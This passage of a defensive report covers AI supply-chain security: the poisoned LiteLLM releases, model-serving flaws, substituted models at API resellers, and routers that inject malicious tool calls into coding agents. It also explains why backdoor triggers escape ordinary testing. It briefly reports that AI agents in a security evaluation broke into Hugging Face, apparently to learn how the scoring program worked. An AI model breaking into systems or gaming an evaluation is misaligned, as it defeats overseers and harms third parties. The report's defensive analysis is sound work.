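A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The start-up file launched a new Python program, which ran the start-up file again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a user whose machine froze traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

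Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes after the first upload at 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM and so are not an independent source, repeat the 40-minute figure in *Security Townhall Updates* and say the packages were gone from PyPI by 16:00. An organisation searching its records should use the longest period, 10:39 to 16:00, which is also the period LiteLLM uses in its warning to anyone who installed or upgraded the package.

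Some users had LiteLLM only because other packages, such as frameworks for building agents, depend on it. Those packages may have installed the newest version automatically. Users of the project's official Docker image, which bundles LiteLLM with the other software it needs, were safe because the image specified an exact version of each dependency.

The source code on GitHub was also clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The attackers had apparently uploaded their packages straight to PyPI. Comparing a package's contents with the public source code can reveal this kind of tampering. LiteLLM later did so for every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found no other altered versions.

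The number of victims is uncertain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines. It is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, and the OECD warns against treating the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry doesn't explain whether an "impacted" organisation had installed a malicious version, lost credentials, or merely used LiteLLM, so its figures are claims rather than a count of thefts.

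### A security scanner as the way in

The LiteLLM team believes that the attack began with Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM used Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes new versions. According to Snyk, attackers had changed the version labels of a Trivy component on 19 March to point to a malicious release. Projects that requested the component by its usual label then received the attackers' code.

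As with models on Hugging Face, the remedy is to pin the full hash of an exact version. The case also shows that security tools need the same checks as other dependencies. A scanner in a release pipeline may run in the same environment as the credentials used to publish the software, which makes it a valuable target.

### A malicious release with a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused its releases, rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing its Docker images. Attackers compromised the new pipeline on 21 October 2026. In its incident reports, LiteLLM (2026) says the pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the machine remotely.

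Checking the signature would not have protected users, because the project's own pipeline had produced it. This time the malicious version reached the project's image registries as well as PyPI, so a team that had switched to the official Docker images after March would have been exposed if it installed the new version. Earlier versions and the private release for enterprise customers were safe.

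Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, so attackers can no longer steal the key and use it elsewhere. But an attacker who controls the signing pipeline could still use it to sign a malicious release.

Attackers have also targeted model libraries. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes an attack on the package that runs Ultralytics' YOLO image models. The attackers added cryptocurrency-mining malware that ran before the model loaded. Scanning the model file would not have found the malware, because it was in the library.

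### Flaws in programs that serve and connect models

Attackers can sometimes exploit a mistake by a package's developers instead of altering the package. Wang and colleagues describe two flaws from 2023 in TorchServe, a serving program for PyTorch models.

The first flaw, CVE-2023-48299, was in the interface that administrators use to add models. TorchServe accepts a model as an archive, a single file that contains several others, and unpacks it into a folder. It did not properly check the file paths inside the archive, so a malicious archive could place files outside that folder, anywhere on the server where TorchServe had permission to write.

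The second flaw, CVE-2023-43654, was that TorchServe by default accepted models from any internet address. An attacker who could reach the management interface could therefore make the server download and run a malicious model. The attacker could do this even if the company's own model was sound, because the malicious model would run alongside it.

Updating the software addresses known flaws like these. Restricting access to the management interface also helps, even against unreported flaws. Wang and colleagues point out that many developers assume their programs will run on a private network, but users often expose them to the open internet without adequate access controls. They cite ShadowRay as an example.

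A model can also expose the machine by doing what a user asks. LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to an organisation's data, had a component that prompted the model to write Python code and then ran it. In CVE-2023-39662, a user could word a request so that the model wrote harmful code, which the library ran without a sandbox. The developers blocked code with certain patterns, but other harmful code got through, leading to another CVE entry. A sandbox would have been a better defence, since no list of patterns can cover every harmful program.

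Wang and colleagues attribute 28 of the 529 vulnerabilities they examined to software that relied too much on a model's output. Testing the model would not fix these flaws, because they are in the program that acts on its output.

### Where known vulnerabilities cluster

The table groups Wang and colleagues' 529 vulnerabilities by type of software.

| Type of software | Vulnerabilities | Share of 529 |
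|---|---|---|
| Applications and user interfaces | 210 | 39.7% |
| Logging and operations tools | 124 | 23.4% |
| Training frameworks | 67 | 12.7% |
| Data indexes, databases and pipelines | 37 | 7.0% |
| Frameworks that coordinate models and tools | 33 | 6.2% |
| Serving and inference programs | 28 | 5.3% |
| Gateways | 10 | 1.9% |
| Other | 20 | 3.8% |

These shares don't measure how dangerous each type is. Gateways had only ten of the vulnerabilities, but a gateway may hold keys for many services. Four heavily examined projects also distort the pattern: AnythingLLM, Lunary, MLflow and PaddlePaddle together had 178 vulnerabilities, a third of the total. Ollama had eight and llama.cpp five, perhaps because they were safer or because fewer people had looked for flaws in them.

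Many of the mistakes are also common in ordinary software. In 130 cases, almost a quarter, a program failed to restrict which files or folders a user could reach. Another 65 involved poor control over what users were allowed to do. In Lunary, for example, people removed from an organisation could still read and change its prompt templates by reusing their old login tokens. A conventional security review could find flaws like these without any knowledge of how the model works.

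Wang and colleagues found 24 failed security fixes, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning work, a flaw let attackers delete files outside the intended folder. The developers changed how the program checked file paths, but the new check still misread some of them, so attackers could again delete those files. A team that has installed a fix therefore still needs to watch for later advisories about the same component.

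### How far vulnerable libraries spread

Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face in July 2025, read their lists of requirements, and traced the further libraries those requirements brought in. They then checked each library's name and version against four public vulnerability databases.

The libraries had 1,229 vulnerabilities, 207 of them rated critical. Forty-nine percent of the applications depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability, and about 70% of these could reduce their exposure by updating. Pillow, a basic image library, had 36 critical vulnerabilities, more than any other library, so an application can be at risk from a component that isn't specific to language models.

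Ma and colleagues found fixes for 1,152 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities (94%), but Wang and colleagues found fixes for only 56.7% of theirs. This may be because Ma and colleagues counted flaws in all the libraries an application used, many of them long established, whereas Wang and colleagues looked at projects built for language models. A company using newer AI tools may therefore have to wait longer for a fix, or restrict access to the affected tool until one is available.

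The 49% is not an estimate for business software, because most of the applications had few users, and 2,498 had 50 likes or fewer. A match also doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the flaw, because an application may never use the vulnerable part of a library. However, the researchers could see only the dependencies that developers listed in their requirements files, so they probably missed some.

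Models and datasets have no comparable vulnerability database, so Ma and colleagues searched user discussions. Their keyword search found 4,407 possible reports about applications, models and datasets, but when the researchers read them, only 393 (8.9%) described a real problem.

### What dependency scanning catches and misses

Security teams can run the same kind of check automatically, with tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot. A dependency scanner works in three steps:

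1. It lists every package an application uses, with its exact version. A bill of materials can supply the list.
2. It looks up each name and version in databases of known vulnerabilities.
3. It reports any matches, usually with the version that contains a fix.

Checking package versions against a vulnerability database works well for flaws like those in TorchServe, once somebody has reported them and the database lists the affected versions. A poisoned release has no entry when it first appears. At 10:45 on 24 March, a scanner that checked LiteLLM 1.82.7 this way would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had yet reported the attack.

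Dependency scanning becomes useful again once someone has identified the bad versions. An organisation can then search its machines for them, but it also has to search its build records, because a temporary machine might have installed a bad version of LiteLLM, had its credentials stolen and been deleted within minutes. LiteLLM's maintainers published scripts that search the records of past automated builds. They advise anyone who installed either bad version to replace every credential on the affected system, because uninstalling the package doesn't make stolen credentials safe.

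Users can also control which versions their machines accept. These are three ways to request LiteLLM in a Python requirements file:

```
litellm
litellm==1.82.6
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:164a3ef3...
```

The first line installs the newest version, which on the morning of 24 March could have been malicious. The second installs a fixed version from before the attack. The third, shown with a shortened hash, also rejects any file whose contents differ from the approved release. Python's installer then requires a hash for every other package too, including indirect dependencies, so it won't install an unexpected package.

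Pinning versions keeps out a poisoned new release, but an organisation that never updates will accumulate known flaws. One compromise is to wait a week before installing routine updates, and to install urgent security fixes sooner after checking them. Both LiteLLM attacks were discovered within a day, so a week's delay would have avoided them. The delay works only because other people install the release first and notice something wrong, and it would not help against malware that stayed hidden for a month.

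Removing unnecessary packages reduces the exposure without that drawback. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official package for calling Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing that package.

### Flagged models in other people's software

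Models can spread through software much as libraries do. A developer writes a model's name into a program, other people copy or install the program, and it downloads the model whenever someone runs it. Nguyen and colleagues studied how often this happened with models that a scanner had already flagged.

They began with 16,977 models on Hugging Face listed in a database run by Protect AI, the maker of ModelScan. The database had flagged them for harmful code that might run during loading, hidden changes to the model's structure, or unsafe operations that might run later. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names and looked for derived models and applications on Hugging Face.

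| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most common model name, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories (almost 5% of all occurrences), belonged to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. Developers use it mainly to check that their programs work, and it seldom reaches ordinary users.

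The next most common model classifies the sentiment of text and had 594 references in 449 repositories. It also appeared in 82 applications and had 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to safetensors. The scanner had flagged the model because its pickle file might run code. One project that used it, Activepieces, is a tool for automating office work that is also distributed as container images. Someone who installs Activepieces could therefore receive a reference to the model without visiting the model's page.

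But a scanner's flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. Ultralytics' own YOLO11 had the most derivatives of any flagged model, 100 of the 419, and YOLO models often trigger false alarms. The totals therefore show how widely people use models that deserve a closer look, and the number of dangerous ones could be far smaller.

The scanner flagged only 43 of the 419 derivatives. It may not have checked the rest, but any of them saved as safetensors would not have inherited harmful code from a parent's pickle file.

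### Whether developers check before loading

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs load flagged models. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. In each file, they replaced the flagged model's name with a marker and used a program to map how the code passed that marker from one step to the next. They then searched the maps for recurring patterns.

The recurring patterns for loading a model fell into four groups. Some programs passed the model's name directly to a loading function, and others stored it in a variable first. A third group passed the name through a function the developer had written. The fourth loaded the model only under some condition, such as when the machine had no saved copy. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin.

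This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in open-source Python code. However, the method looked for frequent patterns, so it could miss a precaution that only a few developers take. A company might also check models on a central server before any program loads them, which would leave no trace in the program's code.

The researchers then looked for code that would load a flagged model in a way that exposed the user to the reported problem. They found 553 instances, of which 533 involved code that might run while the model loaded. In 272 of those, developers had used functions that, according to the study, offer no safeguard. In the other 261, a safeguard existed, but the developer had left it out or turned it off.

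The last figure probably overstates the danger for people with up-to-date software. The researchers counted code as unprotected if it didn't mention PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which PyTorch now turns on by default. The 48 places where developers had explicitly enabled `trust_remote_code` are stronger evidence of risk, because a safer default doesn't protect someone who has overridden it.

Since programs bypass the warnings on Hugging Face's web pages, Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting warnings or approval steps in the download functions. Several frameworks rely on the same few functions, so a change there would reach many programs. An organisation can also search its own code for model names and compare them with the models it has approved. The search should include configuration files, but it will still miss names that a program assembles while running.

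### The hub as a supplier

A model hub is also a supplier. Hugging Face stores the models, controls who can change them and displays the scan results, so a break-in could compromise all three. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

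That aim would not have required changing anyone's model, and a break-in at a hub doesn't by itself make its models unsafe. But the apparent motive doesn't show that every file remained intact. An organisation that recorded a model's hash before the breach can download the model again and check whether the hash still matches. A hash copied from the hub afterwards is weaker evidence, because the attacker might have replaced that too. A signature avoids this problem if the publisher made it with a key that the hub does not hold.

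Organisations that publish models also risk having their access tokens stolen. Their programs often use these tokens to upload files, so a thief could publish a harmful version of a model under the organisation's name. After any breach of a hub, publishers should replace their tokens and check their repositories for changes they did not make.

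## Models used through a provider's API

Checks on a hosted model must rely on its answers, the provider's documents and bills, and sometimes the probability the model assigned to each token.

Token probabilities are more informative than text alone, because two models can write the same word with different probabilities. But four of 11 providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, returned no probabilities in March 2025, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Several large providers also removed or restricted a setting that favours chosen tokens after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities. Most tests therefore use only text.

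A customer of a hosted model faces four main exposures:

| Exposure | Example | Useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes without notice | An update weakens its refusals | Repeat the same tests over time |
| A cheaper or compressed model takes its place | A reseller answers GPT-5 requests with a small open-weight model | Compare answers with a trusted reference |
| An intermediary reads or alters the traffic | A router inserts a command into an answer | Connect directly; limit what an agent may run |
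| Access ends | The provider retires the model or closes | Test a replacement in advance |

### Testing for a changed or substituted model

A statistical test can show whether an endpoint, the address a program sends requests to, behaves differently from a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the developer's official weights, run on the customer's own machine. For a reseller's endpoint, it can be the developer's API. To detect an unannounced change, the customer can use answers saved earlier as the reference.

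The test has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the settings, such as the maximum length and the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary.
2. Send each prompt several times to the reference and to the endpoint.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
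5. Report a difference if no more than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one.

Step 4 is a permutation test. It shows how large the distance tends to be when the source of an answer makes no difference.

For step 3, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure needs a rule k that scores the similarity of two answers. The squared distance is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the endpoint's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets:

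MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, and E is the average. If both sources behave alike, answers from different sources are about as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose a prompt asks the model to pick red or blue. In ten attempts, the reference picks red nine times and the endpoint picks it three times. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't, a rule that *AgentProv* (2026) applies to a model's choice of tools. Pairing each answer with every other answer from the same source gives 90 ordered pairs per source. In the reference, 72 of them match (0.80), and in the endpoint, 48 do (0.53). Between the two sources, 34 of 100 pairs match (0.34). The estimate is therefore

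MMD² = 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65

The 20 answers include eight blues, and there are 184,756 ways to divide them into two groups of ten. That is few enough to count every split instead of sampling:

| Blue answers in the two groups | MMD² | Number of splits | Share with this distance or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 1.24 | 132 | 0.1% |
| 7 and 1 (the actual result) | 0.65 | 3,520 | 2.0% |
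| 6 and 2 | 0.23 | 27,720 | 17.0% |
| 5 and 3 | −0.02 | 88,704 | 65.0% |
| 4 and 4 | −0.11 | 64,680 | 100% |

Only 2% of the splits give a distance of 0.65 or more, so the test reports a difference. If the endpoint had returned blue six times and the reference had returned it twice, the distance would have been 0.23, which is too little evidence of a difference. The distance estimate can fall slightly below zero because it doesn't compare an answer with itself.

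### How well the test works

Long answers almost never match in full, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. They asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per passage. The median power of the test, meaning the share of altered models it detected, was 77.4% for quantised and watermarked versions. The test was much less able to detect a copy that stored weights in 16 bits instead of 32.

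The test was better at detecting a different model. It caught every swap the researchers tried except some within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% threshold, chance would explain only one or two of these. The test doesn't show what caused the other differences. Possible causes include compression, a watermark and a mistake in the serving software.

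Cai and colleagues got much weaker results when they used the test to detect 8-bit copies of smaller models. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an unaltered model. They also trained classifiers to tell the text of full-precision models from that of compressed copies, and these did no better than guessing. A customer who receives a compressed copy may therefore be unable to prove it from text alone, even though compression can change a model's safety.

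Asking a model for its name is even less reliable. The models Cai and colleagues tested usually gave only their family and developer, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed the answer.

A dishonest provider can also evade testing by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, which makes the difference in the answers smaller. It can instead recognise well-known test prompts, answer those with the genuine model, and use the cheaper one for everything else. No test of the answers can reveal a substitution that occurs only on requests the tester never sends. Private prompts that resemble the customer's ordinary work are harder to recognise as tests.

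A customer who can run a local copy of the genuine model can also use the Rank-based Uniformity Test. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the local copy for each prompt, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. If the API runs the same model, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. The test can't check a closed model such as GPT-5, because customers have no local copy of it.

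### A cheaper test with one-word answers

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reduced the cost by asking models to choose from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Even when asked to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and these options differ from one model to another.

The method sends five such prompts 50 times each. For each prompt, it calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both endpoints behave the same way. It then combines the five values:

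T = average of tan(π(½ − p))

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This formula gives most weight to the prompt with the strongest evidence, so one prompt can make the combined p-value small even if the others provide no evidence. For example, if four prompts have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005.

The researchers tested 16 models by substituting each one for every other, for a total of 240 substitutions. They examined costs for four of the models. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right decision more than 99.5% of the time.

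That figure is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate, because the genuine model was only one of the 16 that could be answering. If the test caught every substitution, it could wrongly flag 8% of endpoints serving the genuine model and still be right 99.5% of the time. Miao and colleagues also found that changed settings could make an endpoint fail the test even when the model was the same. A reseller that adds its own system prompt might therefore fail without substituting another model. The method also depends on the endpoint handling the five prompts like any other request.

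### Resellers that claim to offer well-known models

Substitution is a particular concern with resellers, which often charge less than the developer or serve countries where the developer doesn't sell access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. The paper calls them shadow APIs because they don't disclose how they reach the official model.

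The researchers tested eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in total. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model. On two services, for instance, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates on six endpoints they built themselves, three honest and three with substitute models. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of tests and missed the substitutes in 5%. Gao and colleagues' test had a similar false-alarm rate (4.7%) but missed substitutes more often (18.7%). At a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures.

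In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so these don't look like attempts to save money. LLMmap may have confused related models, or the service may have sent requests to whichever version it had available.

A correct match doesn't guarantee the expected quality either. LLMmap identified Gemini-2.5-flash correctly on all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% on each, compared with 83.8% on the official API. The study could not determine why. A customer therefore needs to test a reseller on the actual task and check which model it provides.

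In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, which are services that forward requests to a model provider. Each relay sold one or both of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly but cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times.

Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. In the worst case, a relay's "Opus 5" answered 40.9% of questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly. The link with price is uncertain because a gap this large between the two price groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the researchers did not choose the relays at random.

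The researchers simulated partial substitution by mixing answers from different models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers for Opus 5, the test always detected the substitution. When GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers for Astra, the test detected it only 4% of the time, rising to 77.7% when Luna supplied half. A relay could therefore send many requests to a cheaper model from the same family as the advertised one and still pass the test.

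Results also changed over time. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 relay-model pairs after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a warning. One relay that charged the official price had matched Astra in the first round but scored about 25 percentage points lower in the second. Some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others to the same question were correct. This would be consistent with the relay sending some of its traffic to an older model.

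The table compares the tests that need only text.

| Test | Reference needed | Measured performance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from the genuine model | Median power of 77.4%; below 20% for 8-bit copies of small models | Small changes; recognised prompts |
| One-word choices (Miao and colleagues) | Stored answers from the genuine model | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | Recognised prompts |
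| LLMmap (Zhang and colleagues) | Database of known models | 3% false alarms, 5% missed | Models outside the database; poor service from the right model |
| Knowledge questions (Wu and colleagues) | Same-day answers from the official API | 4% to 100% detection when a quarter of answers came from a substitute | Partial use of a closely related model |

### Intermediaries that read or change the traffic

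A relay can cause harm even if it forwards every request to the right model. Encryption protects the customer's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the provider, but the relay itself decrypts the traffic. It can read prompts, documents and passwords, and change the answer before passing it on.

Altered responses are most dangerous with agents. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a coding agent receives file edits and shell commands through the router. A small change to an edit or command can alter the customer's software without anyone having read the changed text.

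Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for such tampering in 28 paid and 400 free routers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) reports that one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, which tell an agent program what to do. One router behaved normally for 50 requests before it began tampering. Another targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

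The researchers also sent decoy credentials through the routers and checked whether anyone used them. Seventeen free routers used decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service, and one took the money from a cryptocurrency wallet. Such theft does not change the answers a router returns, so comparing them with the official model's would not reveal it.

A request may pass through several routers, and the customer normally chooses only the first. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays to see who would use them. Other people added these relays to their routes and sent about two billion tokens through them, in traffic that included 440 coding-agent sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without approval, so an attacker who controlled the relay could have taken over the machine.

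Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from their relays. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests and ran none of the returned commands. An attack triggered only by a long session or a valuable password would probably not have appeared. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, though none did so in the second round. The researchers could not tell whether the relays had added these calls or had failed to pass on the restriction.

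Billing also showed signs of interference. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, but three relays reported about 4,400. The extra tokens could be a hidden system prompt or false accounting. The researchers could read the account balance at one of these relays and confirmed that it charged for the extra tokens. The price per token was as advertised, so a customer has to compare token counts as well as prices.

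A customer can avoid an outside relay by connecting directly to the provider or by running its own gateway, although with a gateway it then depends on a package such as LiteLLM. In either case, the customer's program should reject any tool call it has not permitted and ask for approval before running commands.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a defence that handles the decrypted traffic inside an enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The customer's program checks this proof before it sends anything. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack in the study. However, it works only if the router's operator adopts it, and it doesn't prove which model the provider runs.

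### Version pinning and repeated tests

The official provider can also change a model. Many providers offer a general name, such as `gpt-5`, that moves to newer versions, and a dated name, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, that should stay with one version. A customer pins the version by requesting the dated name.

Pinning a model name gives weaker protection than pinning a file hash, because the customer can't verify that the name matches the model answering. In Wu and colleagues' study, one relay returned a dated name for 101 of 185 Astra answers and the general name for the rest. The relay controls which name it returns. Even an honest provider may change its filters or serving software without changing the model.

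Pinned versions also expire. Providers usually announce when a version will stop working. The customer should assign someone to watch for these announcements and test the replacement before that date, since a newer version may refuse different requests or format its answers differently.

Between upgrades, customers can detect unannounced changes to a model by running a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and comparing the results with those saved from the first run. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, gives an example that runs daily and raises an alarm if the failure rate rises by more than 5%.

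Normal randomness can trigger such an alarm, because a model usually picks each token partly by chance. Even at settings meant to remove this randomness, differences in how the provider's machines process requests can change an answer. In Wu and colleagues' study, the official Astra model's score ranged from 95.2% to 99.2% across collections, with no known change to the model.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 200 prompts, and an alarm goes off if the failure rate rises by more than five percentage points from one run to the next. If the model hasn't changed, the alarm would still go off about 4% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, this would almost never happen.

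Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise two or three a year. If the customer acts only when a second test with fresh answers also fails, this falls to about one every eight years, provided the two tests use different reference answers. But the customer will also miss more real changes. A test that detects 77% of changes would detect only about 60% if it had to detect each one twice.

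### When access ends

Customers can lose access to a hosted model even when nothing is wrong with the model. In 2026, one relay that Wu and colleagues tested answered ordinary API requests for Claude Opus 5 in the first round. By the second round, less than three weeks later, it required customers to use a particular coding program. Another relay disabled three of the researchers' access keys after the model had refused a request on safety grounds. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 services, four of which had closed by the time their study was published.

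These were resellers, which are less stable than large developers, but official access can end too. A public agency could lose a model if the government excludes the model's supplier, and Anthropic's court cases concern that power. An organisation that can't tolerate an interruption needs a second model already tested with its own prompts and tools. If that model is open-weight and the organisation keeps a copy of the files, no provider can switch it off.

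### What a provider may keep

A hosted model's provider receives everything the customer sends, including any documents or customer records in the prompt. The contract should state how long the provider keeps this material, whether it may train on it, which staff and subcontractors can read it, and how the customer can have it deleted. Terms for a free or personal account may differ from those for a business account. The customer can't check compliance by testing the model, because storing conversations needn't change its answers. A relay is another party that can keep the data, and the customer often has no enforceable contract with it. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. The safest course is to remove passwords and unnecessary personal details before sending a request, and to process material that must not leave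 the organisation only with a model it runs itself.

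## How supply-chain scans fit with content and adversarial testing

Supply-chain scans, content tests and adversarial tests use different evidence about the same model, so none of them can replace another. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can inspect every file and still not know how the model will respond to customers. If it tests only the model's answers, it may not know who made the model or what the files do when they load.

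| | Supply-chain scan | Content testing | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | Files, hashes, signatures, publisher details, software versions | The running model and a fixed set of prompts | The running model, usually with its tools, and a person or program looking for weaknesses |
| What it observes | Code in files, differences from the original, known flaws, traces of tampering | How often answers are harmful, biased or false, or reveal private information | Which inputs make the model break its rules, and how much effort it takes to find them |
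| What it can reveal | Malicious code, an impostor, an altered template, a vulnerable library, some backdoors | Weak refusals, poor answers to ordinary requests | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, misuse of tools |
| What a clean result means | The parts examined show no recognised sign of trouble | Failures are rare on prompts like the ones tested | This search, with this much effort, found no way in |

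Looking for backdoors is part of a supply-chain scan because a backdoor is a form of tampering, but most methods for finding one have to run the model, as content and adversarial tests do. Wang and colleagues class backdoors as a content-safety problem. An organisation with separate security and testing teams has to decide which team will look for them, or neither may do it.

Wang and colleagues also say that researchers have concentrated on content safety and overlooked flaws in the surrounding software. Promptfoo says most security teams concentrate on malicious code because they know it from ordinary software, but it gives no figures. Both could be right, since they are describing different groups.

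### How toolmakers describe their own scope

Checkmarx's *LLM Scanner* is a commercial tool that looks for dangerous code in Python files, notebooks, pickle-based weights, shell scripts and archives without running the model. Checkmarx states that the scanner does not test for prompt injection or examine the model's behaviour or output, so a clean report is no evidence about whether the model resists jailbreaks. Checkmarx also states that the scanner needs access to the model's files, so customers can't use it on a hosted model.

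Promptfoo makes the same division between code-execution risks, which a scanner can find by reading files, and behavioural risks, which include weakened safety training, poisoned data and unannounced changes by a provider. Code-execution risks affect organisations that host the weights themselves, while behavioural risks affect everyone who uses a language model. Promptfoo makes tools for both, so it benefits if customers think they need both. Checkmarx's statement is better evidence, because a company selling a scanner has little reason to understate what the scanner covers.

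### Why thousands of normal answers do not exclude a backdoor

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger, and a fraction q of the prompts a tester might choose contain it. Each prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − q. If the tester chooses n prompts independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

P(all n miss) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million (q = 0.000001), a tester who runs 10,000 prompts has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing unusual (0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99).

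| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 prompts all miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | About 3 million |

At one prompt per second, three million prompts would take about 35 days.

A clean test should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion about rare triggers. If an organisation thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a one-in-a-million trigger, 10,000 normal answers lower that to

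(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0099

or 0.99%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that every triggered prompt produces bad behaviour and that the tester recognises it. If only half do, the tester needs twice as many prompts. An attacker can also choose a trigger that no test prompt contains, such as an invented word. Then q is zero, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not reveal the trigger. The attacker can still type that word into the finished product, so the trigger may occur often in use.

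Ordinary tests work against common triggers, such as the "What is" that activated the malicious templates. If one test prompt in ten contained those words, 25 prompts would have about a 7% chance of missing the trigger, and 100 prompts would have almost no chance of missing it. The tester would have to check both the text the model wrote and the commands it requested.

Adversarial testing searches for bad behaviour instead of sampling prompts, but the search needs clues about what to try next. Someone looking for a jailbreak can build on partial success, for example by keeping a wording that made the model answer half the question. Some backdoors give similar clues by reacting to fragments of their trigger, but others do nothing until the whole trigger is present, so partial guesses don't help the tester find it.

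### A clean file with no refusals left

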